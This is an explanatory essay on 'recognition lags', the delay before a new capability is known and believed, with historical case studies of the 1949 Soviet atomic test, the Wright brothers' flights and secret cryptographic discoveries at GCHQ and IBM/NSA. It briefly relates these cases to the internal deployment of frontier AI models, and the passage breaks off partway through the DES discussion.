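# Recognition lags: how long new technical capabilities go unknown or disbelieved, and what this means for frontier AI

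## What is a recognition lag and how is it measured?

A recognition lag is the time between someone becoming able to do something new and a given audience accepting that they can. Inventors, companies and states have all had working technology that the rest of the world did not know about or did not believe in. The lag can last days or decades, and it comes partly from secrecy and partly from disbelief. After recognition, more time usually passes before anyone with authority acts. Recognition lags matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies can use their strongest systems internally before outsiders can examine them.

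A capability here is something its holder can reliably do, so even a good theory that somebody could do it does not count.

### The economic origin of the term

The term comes from the economics of recessions. Milton Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), asked whether a government could smooth out booms and slumps by adjusting taxes, spending or the money supply as events required. He thought such adjustments might well make them worse, because they take effect late. He divided the delay into the time between the need for action and the recognition of that need, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. Later economists named these intervals the recognition lag, the decision lag and the outside lag, and grouped the first two as the "inside lag".

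Friedman divided the lag this way because different policies are delayed at different stages. A central bank can buy or sell securities almost at once, but a tax change has to wait while officials print forms and taxpayers adjust their procedures, and public works take even longer to start. He guessed that the order reverses once a measure is under way, because a building project hires people immediately while a change in the money supply affects the economy slowly, but he admitted that much of this was conjecture. In a later article, excerpted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), he added that inertia and politics make governments slow to reverse a policy that has gone wrong.

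He also saw that the recognition lag could in principle be negative, since a government with an accurate forecast could respond to a slump before it began. Because forecasters had a poor record, he recommended giving up on prediction and instead evaluating the current situation as promptly as possible.

Friedman treated noticing as a single step, which is reasonable for a recession because nobody tries to hide one. But the owner of a new weapon or codebreaking method often works hard to keep it secret, so for technology it helps to separate when evidence arrives from when the audience accepts it.

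### Five dates and four intervals

Measuring the whole sequence takes five dates:

- t0: the capability works.
- t1: credible evidence of it reaches the audience.
- t2: the audience accepts that it is real.
- t3: the audience, or whoever acts for it, decides to do something.
- t4: the measure takes effect.

Four intervals lie between them. The disclosure lag is t1 − t0, the belief lag t2 − t1, the decision lag t3 − t2 and the implementation lag t4 − t3. The recognition lag covers the stretch up to acceptance:

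recognition lag = t2 − t0 = disclosure lag + belief lag

Two cases with recognition lags of the same length can need different remedies. A law that forces a company to report its discoveries shortens the disclosure lag, but it doesn't help when officials already have the report and don't believe it.

Each date requires judgment. Historians can dispute t0, as they do for the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Setting t1 means deciding how much evidence is enough to be "credible". Acceptance is even harder to date, because people seldom write down the day they changed their minds, so one usually has to use a stand-in such as a signed report or an official statement. Each audience also has its own t1 and t2, so a recognition lag can only be measured for a specified audience. An intelligence agency may know something years before the legislature that funds it, and specialists may accept a result while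 newspapers still treat it as a rumour.

Recognising a capability is different from forecasting it, adopting it or learning that it does harm. A forecast concerns a capability that does not exist yet, and a person can forecast badly and still recognise quickly. Adoption means use, and most people accept that submarines are real without ever having boarded one. Smokers always knew that cigarettes existed, but the harm took decades to establish because the statistics built up slowly. Delays of that sort can be long even when nobody hides anything or is unreasonable, so counting them as recognition lags would inflate the averages.

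### Frontier AI, release and internal deployment

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, and "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When a developer releases a model, customers can use it and outsiders can test it. Internal deployment, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines it, means that the developer makes the model available only inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used internally for valuable work, such as automating the company's own research. So t0 occurs inside the company, and for most outsiders t1 comes with the release unless the company tells them earlier or somebody leaks the information. Until then the model is a private capability, known only to its holder and those the holder has told. According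 to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no reliable independent way to find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, which makes the lag for unreleased models hard to measure.

### A worked case: the Soviet atomic test of 1949

The first Soviet atomic test is an unusually clear example of a recognition lag because nearly every stage left a dated record. At 7:00 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. William Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode for the National Security Archive, notes that Soviet leaders did not know the United States had any means of detecting a test.

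The means of detection were new. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, had ordered the Army Air Forces to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. An atomic explosion in the open air releases fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, and the wind carries them across borders. An aircraft can collect them on filter paper, and a counter then registers their decay. The fragments decay at different known rates, so chemists can estimate from their proportions when the explosion happened. The Air Force tried the method on American tests in the Pacific in 1948, and by the spring of 1949 it was flying regular patrols.

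On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter for three hours at 18,000 feet. The filter measured 85 counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The Air Force had lowered that threshold from 100 only on 1 August, so the filter would not have triggered an alert under the old rule. A second filter from the same flight measured 153, enough for an alert under either rule. Doyle Northrup, who had been technical director of the detection office, and Donald Rock later told the story in the CIA's classified journal.

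It was the system's 112th alert, and Burr attributes the previous 111 to natural causes, so there was little reason for alarm. *Atomic Shield*, Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gives the dates of what followed. Before dawn on 7 September, laboratory analysis found fission isotopes, which ruled out a volcano but not a reactor accident. After more flights, the Air Force had more than 500 radioactive samples by 16 September. On 19 September a panel under Vannevar Bush, who had run American military science during the war, questioned the scientists and agreed unanimously that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb. President Truman told the public on 23 September. On 31 January 1950 he decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that draws its energy from fusing light atoms.

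| Date | Event | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| t0: 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb | – |
| t1: 3 September 1949 | An American plane collects radioactive debris | 5 (disclosure lag) |
| t2: 19 September 1949 | The Bush panel accepts that a bomb exploded | 16 (belief lag) |
| t3: 31 January 1950 | Truman decides to pursue the hydrogen bomb | 134 (decision lag) |
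| t4: 1 November 1952 | The United States explodes its first large hydrogen device | 1,005 (implementation lag) |

The recognition lag for the American government is 21 days. Someone who thinks that a filter barely over the threshold was not yet credible evidence could move t1 to 7 September. The disclosure lag would then be 9 days and the belief lag 12, which still add up to 21. The implementation lag in the last row is less certain, because the 1952 device was no use as a weapon. Time's *THE ATOM* dates the first American hydrogen bomb that a plane could drop to 1 March 1954, which would lengthen the implementation lag to 1,490 days.

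US officials spent very little of the 134-day decision lag doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners, was already drafting a call for a "quantum jump" in weapons on 30 September. The Commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, political and technical grounds, and in November three of the five commissioners opposed all-out development. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the congressional committee on atomic energy pushed for it. Officials also faced a real technical question, since in September nobody knew how to produce the temperatures and pressures the weapon needed.

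### Whose recognition?

The lag was 21 days for one audience but only minutes for Stalin. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, when his secret-police chief, Lavrenti Beria, telephoned with the good news, Stalin replied that he already knew, because he had placed his own man at the site.

Most officials in Washington who had seen the evidence accepted it by 14 September, but Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, did not. His deputy for atomic energy told him that 95 per cent of the experts were satisfied, and Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee, heard nothing until 22 September, 24 days after the test, although some three hundred people knew by then. The public waited 25 days. Part of that delay was deliberate, because Truman hesitated to release the news during a currency crisis and while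 the United Nations was in session. Northrup and Rock recall that officials were still discussing a short delay on the 23rd when a caller warned them that a rumour had reached the news wires.

Truman's recognition lag is hard to measure. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote to him about abnormal radioactivity on 9 September, in a memorandum that History News Network describes. On 20 September, a day after the panel met, Truman was still not certain that the Russians had the bomb. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) refers to "an atomic explosion" and avoids the word "bomb", which Hewlett and Duncan think may reflect his reservations. In early 1953, just out of office, he told a reporter, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS* pointed out that this reversed years of his own administration's announcements.

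If he meant it, he made the decision at t3 without ever reaching acceptance, t2. People sometimes act on evidence they only half believe, so a scheme that puts acceptance before decision will sometimes misdescribe them. The date of the panel's finding is still the best single date for the government as a whole, because the finding was formal, unanimous and based on all the data. Choosing 14 September or 23 September instead would give a recognition lag of 16 or 25 days, so the choice makes little difference.

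### Monitoring and forecasting

The Americans recognised the Soviet test quickly, though they had badly failed to predict it. According to Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), analysts in October 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, with mid-1950 a remote possibility. Steury concludes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". War on the Rocks reports worse predictions from Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project and expected the Soviets to take twenty years, and from Truman, who thought they would never succeed.

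The analysts' central mistake was to rely on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little usable uranium ore. They had contrary evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which was shipping out 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a material used to extract uranium metal. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied far more uranium than the surveys allowed, but they continued to rely on the surveys.

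Steury dates the last appearance of the CIA's mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb to 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr found the same estimate in a CIA paper dated 20 September, the day after the Bush panel agreed that the bomb existed. When Congress asked about this in October, Hillenkoetter defended the CIA's record by saying the estimate was off by a few months. That is true only if the error is measured from mid-1950, which his analysts had called remotely possible, and the error is nearly four years if measured from mid-1953.

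The detection network took three weeks to reach a conclusion that its own government's forecasters had expected to be years away. Friedman had given much the same advice about recessions a year earlier, and it held up well here. But an atomic explosion in the open air is unusually easy to monitor, because secrecy can't stop the debris from drifting over the Pacific. Neither a mathematical discovery in a locked drawer nor a model running in a company's data centre leaves a trace like this.

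Even for bombs, the network came close to failing. At the time, its acoustic and seismic stations yielded no usable sign of the test, so the evidence came from radioactive debris. The budget was also shrinking. The Air Force had asked for 30 million dollars for detection research and got 6 million, and a Pentagon committee thought the money would do more good in other fields. On 16 September 1949, when the samples were already in the laboratories, an order to stop further spending on detection had just received final approval, and the chairman of the board responsible had to reverse it.

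## Why were the Wright brothers' flights not widely believed until 1908?

Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Most people did not accept that they could fly until August and September 1908, when the brothers flew before crowds in France and Virginia. A flight leaves no physical evidence for others to examine, so for four years and eight months outsiders had to trust the brothers, trust witnesses, or see a flight for themselves. Some experts did refuse to look, as the popular version of the story says, but for more than half of that time there was nothing to see because the brothers had stopped flying.

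### The flights of 1903 to 1905

The brothers made four flights in one day at Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, covering 120, 175, 180 and 852 feet (*The First To Fly*, American Heritage, 2024), and they took photographs. The first newspaper stories were badly wrong, and Wilbur sent the press a correction. He then told their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, in a letter that they would release nothing more for the time being, "as we prefer to keep the story to ourselves" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright, 1904).

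The Wrights' 1903 aircraft could not turn, and Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* describes it as possibly "the worst airplane ever to fly". They spent the 1904 and 1905 seasons at Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton. They flew their first full circle on 20 September 1904, and on 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew about 24 miles in 38 minutes. The start date, t0, could be December 1903 if the capability is getting off the ground under power, or October 1905 if it is a useful aeroplane.

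A road and an electric railway ran past the pasture, so the flights were in public view. In his magazine article *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, the journalist Fred Kelly writes that the brothers invited every Dayton and Cincinnati newspaper to their first trial there, in May 1904. A dozen or more reporters came. The engine misfired, the wind dropped, and the machine rose a few feet and travelled about sixty. One or two reporters returned the next day, when the engine was still failing, and none came again. Passengers who had seen later flights from the railway used to visit the Dayton *Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. Its former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

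Amos Root, who published a beekeeping magazine in Medina, Ohio, drove 175 miles to visit the Wrights and saw the first circular flight. He printed his account on 1 January 1905 and offered it free to *Scientific American*. According to Kelly's *The Wright Brothers* (1943), its editor replied that the copy had not arrived, Root sent another, and the magazine ignored it.

Kelly thought that the Wrights' secrecy was a legend, but his book needs some care because Orville authorised it and corrected the manuscript. Other sources disagree. Scientific American reported in June 1904 that the brothers had kept the May trial in "great secrecy", and East Carolina University's guide to the press coverage says that they avoided reporters and photographers for fear of revealing how they controlled the machine. Even Kelly reports that they asked a visitor not to take pictures and told William Fouts, a druggist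 who saw one of the long flights of October 1905, to keep quiet about it. The brothers seem to have been fairly relaxed about people knowing that they flew, but much more careful about people learning how they did it.

After Fouts talked, the *Daily News* reported on 5 October that the Wrights were making sensational flights every day. A crowd went out to the pasture but found nothing happening. The brothers made one more short flight on 16 October, with no onlookers, and did not fly again until May 1908.

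### What the War Department asked for

On 18 January 1905 the brothers wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, that they had made 105 flights the previous year and that their machine was ready for scouting and carrying messages in war. They offered to sell the government either machines "of agreed specification, at a contract price" or everything they knew and a licence to their patents. Nevin had planned to take the letter to the Secretary of War himself but fell ill, as Wright (1905) explained to Chanute that June. His staff forwarded it without a cover note, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* (2004).

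The Wrights' letter reached the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, the Army body that assessed new weapons. The Board replied on 24 January that it could not pay to develop flying machines, and that it would not consider a device until its inventor had brought it "to the stage of practical operation" at his own expense. The Wrights had not asked for development money, and they had told the Board that the machine was practical.

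Chanute persuaded the brothers to try again. On 9 October 1905, four days after the 24-mile flight, they offered the Army a machine that it would not have to accept until the machine had flown at least 25 miles in trials. The Board replied with the same paragraph about financial assistance and asked for the price, a delivery date, and drawings detailed enough to judge whether the machine would work. The brothers asked what performance the Army wanted and offered to prove their ability "whenever desired". On 24 October the Board resolved that it did not "care to formulate any requirements" until somebody produced a machine that had flown level with an operator aboard.

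The Board had recently lost money and been embarrassed over a flying machine. From 1898 it had given $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had flown an unmanned steam-powered model two years earlier. Langley insisted on secrecy and spent most of the grant on a houseboat, a turntable and a catapult. His full-sized machine crashed twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Miller (2002) writes in *Kept Alive by the Postman* that the press then ridiculed Langley, congressmen accused the War Department of wasting public funds, and "inventors, visionaries, and crackpots" pestered the Army for a share of the money.

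Kelly says the Army did not believe in flying machines and would not investigate. Miller, an Air Force historian, thinks the Army was "never as backward" as writers on aviation have claimed, and that the Wrights had approached it "rather clumsily". Both are partly right. Langley's failure explains why the Board was wary, but not why it twice turned down a request for money that the Wrights had not made. Even a wary Board could have sent an officer to Dayton by train, but it never did. Kelly leaves out Nevin's illness and the missing cover note, which made the Wrights' first letter look like any other letter from an inventor.

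He is also too kind to the brothers about what happened next. In May 1906 General William Crozier, by then the Board's president, wrote to a senator that the Board would consider any proposition the Wrights made. They answered, through a friend, that they were ready to negotiate but would not take the initiative again. Crozier talked of sending a representative to Dayton but did not send one, and both sides lost about a year, largely because of pride. The Board was still discouraging other people, too. In January 1907 its recorder told a correspondent that its policy on "flying machines" had not changed, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's summary of *Letter from Samson W. Fuller to John H. Lorimer* (Fuller, 1907).

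### Scientific American reverses itself

The brothers were more forthcoming with Europeans. In November 1905 they wrote an account of their flights, and a member of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain read it to the Society the next month (*Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright*, 1906). They sent similar details to Captain Ferdinand Ferber of the French army, and a Paris motoring paper published them.

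Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (13 January 1906) responded to that French report. The magazine argued mainly from the silence of the American press, asking how such flights could have escaped the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". It also asked why the Wrights would offer the machine to France, since they would surely have gone to their own government first. Both arguments were sensible but rested on mistakes. Reporters had come in 1904 and lost interest, and two Ohio papers had carried the story in October 1905. The Wrights had gone to their own government first. The magazine had no easy way of knowing that, because the letters were private, but it had less excuse for overlooking Root.

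Scientific American then made enquiries, which the Army had not done. In March 1906 the brothers gave the Aero Club of America a list of seventeen eyewitnesses. The magazine sent questions to all of them and received eleven replies. On 7 April, *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (Scientific American, 1906) reported the long flights as fact. The magazine had ridiculed the Wrights' claims twelve weeks earlier, and no one on its staff had yet seen the machine. In December it published an editorial, "Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane", which is listed first among the features in the contents (Scientific American, 1906).

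### A seller who will not show and a buyer who will not pay unseen

Governments were harder to satisfy than magazines. None would pay $100,000 or more for an aeroplane its officers had never seen fly, and the Wrights refused to fly it for them without a signed contract.

The brothers were afraid of being copied. Their main invention was a way to control the machine by twisting its wings. One side then met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more than the other, which let the pilot level the machine or bank it into a turn. An engineer might work this out by watching closely or from a photograph. The brothers had applied for a patent on 23 March 1903 but did not receive it until 22 May 1906 (NASA 2023). Their fear was reasonable, because Chanute had described their 1902 glider in Paris in 1903, and by the end of January 1904 French enthusiasts were building at least six gliders of that type.

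Potential buyers had heard many false claims of flight. The British government still sent Lieutenant Colonel John Capper to Dayton in the autumn of 1904, where he saw photographs and asked for a proposal. The Wrights offered a machine at £500 for each mile of its longest trial flight, with nothing to pay if it failed to cover ten miles. On those terms, a repeat of the 24-mile flight would have cost £12,000. In November 1905 the British military attaché in Washington asked to see the machine fly. The Wrights replied that they had finished for the year but that he was welcome to come and talk to witnesses. He answered that the War Office already had plenty of descriptions from people who were supposed to have seen aeroplanes fly, and that it wanted him to see a flight himself. Chanute (1905) had warned the brothers about this a few days earlier. The British gave up in December 1906, after 24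 letters.

Buyers had reason to turn down even a contract that cost nothing if the machine failed. The official who signed it would have had to find a large sum in case the machine worked, and would have looked foolish if it didn't. The Board told the Wrights in 1907 that it did not have $100,000 and would need to ask Congress, which had already complained about Langley. Most people who offered the Army flying machines also could not build one. When the Army finally invited bids, it received more than forty, mostly from quacks, so an officer who dismissed such an offer would nearly always have been right.

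The lack of a patent can explain why the brothers would not fly for anyone between October 1905 and May 1906, but that is only about a quarter of the time they stayed on the ground. After that they were protecting their know-how and their price. Wilbur believed that they were five years ahead of everyone else and could wait. Chanute suspected by late 1907 that European governments were stalling until competitors forced the price down. The brothers' position weakened as competitors appeared. Alberto Santos-Dumont made a hop of about 200 feet in France in October 1906, and Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circle in January 1908.

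In the spring of 1907 the Wrights thought of a way to prove they could fly without letting anyone examine their machine. President Theodore Roosevelt was due to review the fleet off Virginia on 26 April, and they planned to appear overhead without warning, circle the battleships and fly away. They began testing floats on the river at Dayton, but a passenger trying to help tipped the rig under water and damaged the propellers. They gave up the idea after a dam broke.

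Personal connections worked better. The Aero Club president's brother-in-law, a member of Congress, wrote to Roosevelt, and in May 1907 the Board reopened the correspondence. Frank Lahm, a young lieutenant, also urged the Signal Corps not to let the invention go abroad. Wilbur appeared before the Board on 5 December and asked for $25,000, a quarter of the earlier price. The Army found the money in a fund left over from the Spanish–American War.

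Later that month the Signal Corps advertised for a machine that could carry two people and fuel for 125 miles, stay up for an hour and land undamaged (National Archives, *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, 2019). The New York *Globe* objected that nobody had built anything close to it. On 10 February 1908 the Army signed a contract to pay the Wrights only if their machine passed its trials. The brothers had offered much the same arrangement, at a different price, in October 1905.

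### Le Mans and Fort Myer

In May 1908 the brothers went back to Kitty Hawk to practise, and reporters followed them. Byron Newton of the New York *Herald* arrived "a pronounced skeptic", but after watching one flight he wrote, "I believe all these things now and much more", according to National Geographic's *The Wright Brothers built this plane*. Readers who had only his report to go on were slower to believe.

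Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans on 8 August 1908. The flight lasted about two minutes, but he made tight, banked turns, and the French aviators in the crowd were used to machines that skidded through wide, flat ones. "We are as children compared to the Wrights," one of them said. Orville began the Army's trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 3 September and was soon staying up for more than an hour. Tom Crouch, a biographer of the brothers, writes in Smithsonian magazine's *1908* that no sceptics were left by the end of the year.

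On 17 September 1908 a propeller split and Orville crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army extended the trials by a year rather than going back to doubting the machine, and accepted the aeroplane on 2 August 1909. Congress did not pass a law to regulate civil aviation until 1926.

### How much of the delay was disbelief?

There were 1,696 days between the first flight and Le Mans. The table divides them into a disclosure lag and a belief lag, using both start dates and two candidates for the first credible evidence: the eyewitness testimony that *Scientific American* printed on 7 April 1906, and the week beginning 8 May 1908, when reporters could watch for themselves.

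| Capability works (t0) | Credible evidence arrives (t1) | Disclosure lag, days | Belief lag, days | Belief lag as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | Printed testimony, April 1906 | 842 | 854 | 50% |
| 17 December 1903 | Flights before reporters, May 1908 | 1,604 | 92 | 5% |
| 5 October 1905 | Printed testimony, April 1906 | 184 | 854 | 82% |
| 5 October 1905 | Flights before reporters, May 1908 | 946 | 92 | 9% |

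If testimony was enough to justify belief, measuring the delay from 1905 instead of 1903 makes disbelief look like the main cause, because it leaves out nearly two years in which little credible evidence had reached the public. If belief required a public demonstration, the starting year hardly matters, because almost the whole delay came from the Wrights withholding one.

The testimony was good enough to convince a magazine that had been mocking the claims three months earlier, so the 854 days do include real disbelief. But the Wrights could have ended the delay on any calm day by flying in front of the doubters. Root, Newton, the French aviators and the railway passengers who pestered the *Daily News* all seem to have believed as soon as they saw a proper flight. After October 1905, withheld proof was therefore a larger cause of the delay than disbelief.

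The popular story fits the year before that much better. During the 380 days between the first full circle and the 24-mile flight, a reporter could have taken the electric railway to the pasture, though the brothers did not fly in winter. Kelly was a reporter in Xenia, eleven miles away, when he noticed an item about the Wrights in a village weekly. He was so sure it was nonsense that he didn't go and look.

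## How long did secret discoveries in cryptography stay hidden?

A discovery in cryptography, the making and breaking of ciphers, needs no airfield or test range, so its holder can keep it secret by saying nothing. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians found a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, and Americans at IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a powerful new way to attack ciphers. Outsiders rediscovered the British method after about three years and the American one after about sixteen. Public confirmation that someone else had been first came 24 years after the original British discovery and 20 years after the American one.

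### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a key, the secret setting that scrambles and unscrambles a message. Armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard vast numbers of keys. James Ellis worked on this problem at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency. He wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everybody there thought it obvious that secure communication required a secret key, so nobody looked for a way to do without one.

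Ellis changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from October 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he had added it. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no key. Ellis realised it worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night he asked himself whether an ordinary cipher could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that it could.

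The proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, treats ciphers as enormous look-up tables. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message together in a second table and sends back the entry, z. The recipient then looks up z and k together in a third table to recover the message. An interceptor can have all three tables and see both x and z, but he needs k to use the third table, and he cannot work backwards from x to k if the tables are large and random enough.

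In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares public-key cryptography to a padlock. Bob supplies post offices with open padlocks that anyone can snap shut, but he keeps the only key. Alice uses one to lock the box she is sending him.

Ellis had shown that such a system could exist, but it would have needed impossibly large tables. For more than three years, nobody at GCHQ could find a practical substitute for them, so GCHQ could not yet use the idea.

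Clifford Cocks found the substitute within six weeks of joining the agency. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls that a mentor described the problem to him one afternoon and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. He had been studying number theory and had not realised how many colleagues had already failed, some of whom thought the idea was crazy.

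Cocks needed a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and he chose multiplying two large prime numbers. The method in Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November, has three steps:

1. The recipient picks primes P and Q and sends out their product, N.
2. The sender writes the message as a number C smaller than N, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder, D.
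3. The recipient uses P and Q to calculate two further numbers, P′ and Q′. Dividing D^P′ by Q and D^Q′ by P leaves two remainders that together identify C.

Suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so N is 35, and the message is 12. The sender's calculation gives 3. The recipient works out that P′ is 5 and Q′ is 3. Then 3^5 is 243, which leaves 5 when divided by 7, and 3^3 is 27, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 with both remainders is 12.

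The number 35 is easy to factor, but large numbers are much harder. Cocks estimated that an interceptor's work would grow roughly as the fourth root of the number N, so every four extra digits would multiply that work by ten. The sender's and recipient's work would grow far more slowly.

His colleague and childhood friend Malcolm Williamson soon described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). It works like a box with two locks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back, the sender removes the first lock and posts it again, and the recipient removes the second. Raising numbers to powers can serve as the locks because the order of the powers doesn't matter.

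Williamson later simplified this. Both sides know a number x. One side picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks b and sends x^b. Each raises what it receives to its own secret power, so both end up with x^(ab) and can use it as a key. An interceptor who sees x^a and x^b has no known quick way to calculate x^(ab).

### Twenty years of silence after the rediscovery

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly suggested the same general idea at a New York conference in June 1976. In November they published a key-exchange method that Ellis calls identical to Williamson's, except for a restriction to prime numbers. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a practical encryption method, later known as RSA, in a memo dated 4 April 1977. Cocks's version is a special case of it. Cocks learned of RSA from *Scientific American*.

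GCHQ still said nothing until 16 December 1997, when it put the first of six papers on the internet, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. Ellis had died less than a month earlier. The immediate reason for publishing was that Cocks was about to give a talk on a new public-key idea, and GCHQ expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the early versions. Academics had heard rumours for years and kept asking him, which he found awkward. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's original 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT in 2016, 46 years after Ellis wrote them.

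Ellis explained that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only for historical accuracy, and only after somebody has clearly shown that keeping it has no further benefit. Under that rule, nobody has to justify staying silent. Ellis thought in 1987 that the time had come to tell the story, but GCHQ waited another ten years. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* gives a different motive, that GCHQ did not want to reveal how closely it worked with the NSA. This better explains the silence after 1977, when the method itself was no longer secret.

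The long silence also made GCHQ's claim to have been first harder to check. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* calls the parallel with the academic work astonishing, but only "if authentic and complete", because GCHQ's evidence came from its own files. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* now accepts that the British developed the methods secretly and that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of their work.

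### Did GCHQ know what it had?

GCHQ took the discovery seriously enough to share it with allied agencies and study how to use it, but decided the method was too expensive. It was meant to save money on distributing keys, yet the computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. Cocks thinks the decision was correct at the time.

*Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 10 August 1976) estimates that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Williamson thought that special equipment could easily reach the speed of a telegraph. He was more worried about security, and had put off writing the paper partly because "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He had no proof that his method was safe, which bothered him even though he admitted that the same was true of ordinary ciphers.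 Diffie and Hellman had spoken in New York two months earlier, but his list of references does not include them.

Cocks told Chalkdust that he had no idea how important his work would be, because hardly anyone outside governments then used cryptography. GCHQ seems to have judged the method's value correctly for its existing users, who could already send keys by courier. Nobody at the agency appears to have foreseen that the internet would create millions of users who needed to pay strangers.

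### How differential cryptanalysis works

The American secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed after a bank asked it to protect messages from cash machines. The National Bureau of Standards adopted the cipher in 1977 for unclassified government data. The NSA evaluated IBM's design and gave technical advice.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. In each round, it combines half of the 64 bits with some of the key bits using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. It then feeds the result through eight small look-up tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

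Don Coppersmith helped IBM design the S-boxes. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that an attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by encrypting two messages and following the difference between them. If a and b are bits of the two messages and k is a key bit, then

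(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

so the key drops out. The S-boxes do alter the difference, but not evenly. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. An attacker strings together likely steps like this one to predict the difference at the end. He then gets the target's machine to encrypt huge numbers of chosen pairs, and when the predicted difference appears he can deduce bits of the key.

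The probabilities of the steps multiply, so IBM made each step unlikely and made the attack require many of them. No output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and the wiring between rounds spread each difference over more S-boxes. The attacker's best pattern had about a 1 in 234 chance of holding through two rounds, and he needed it to hold through about twelve. Since 234 to the sixth power is about 160 trillion, he would need roughly that many chosen messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack, arrived at the same figure. It is smaller than the 72 quadrillion possible keys, but an attacker can try keys on his own computer, whereas the target's machine has to encrypt the chosen messages for him.

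IBM's team knew all this by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team published the complete cipher but not the reasons for its design. Publishing the reasons would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced America's advantage over other countries.

### A visible trace that outsiders misread

In a Stanford report issued in September 1976, Hellman, Diffie and five co-authors worked out several of the S-box rules by reverse engineering, as Coppersmith acknowledges. These outsiders had found deliberate structure but did not know its purpose.

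At a government workshop in September 1977, participants complained that they could not fully assess DES because IBM would not share all its design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM replied that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly.

Many people suspected, with some reason, that DES had a back door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which makes it easier to try every possible key. At the first workshop, in 1976, one scientist had argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do this within a day. But the NSA had also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have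 been risky if it knew the cipher was flawed.

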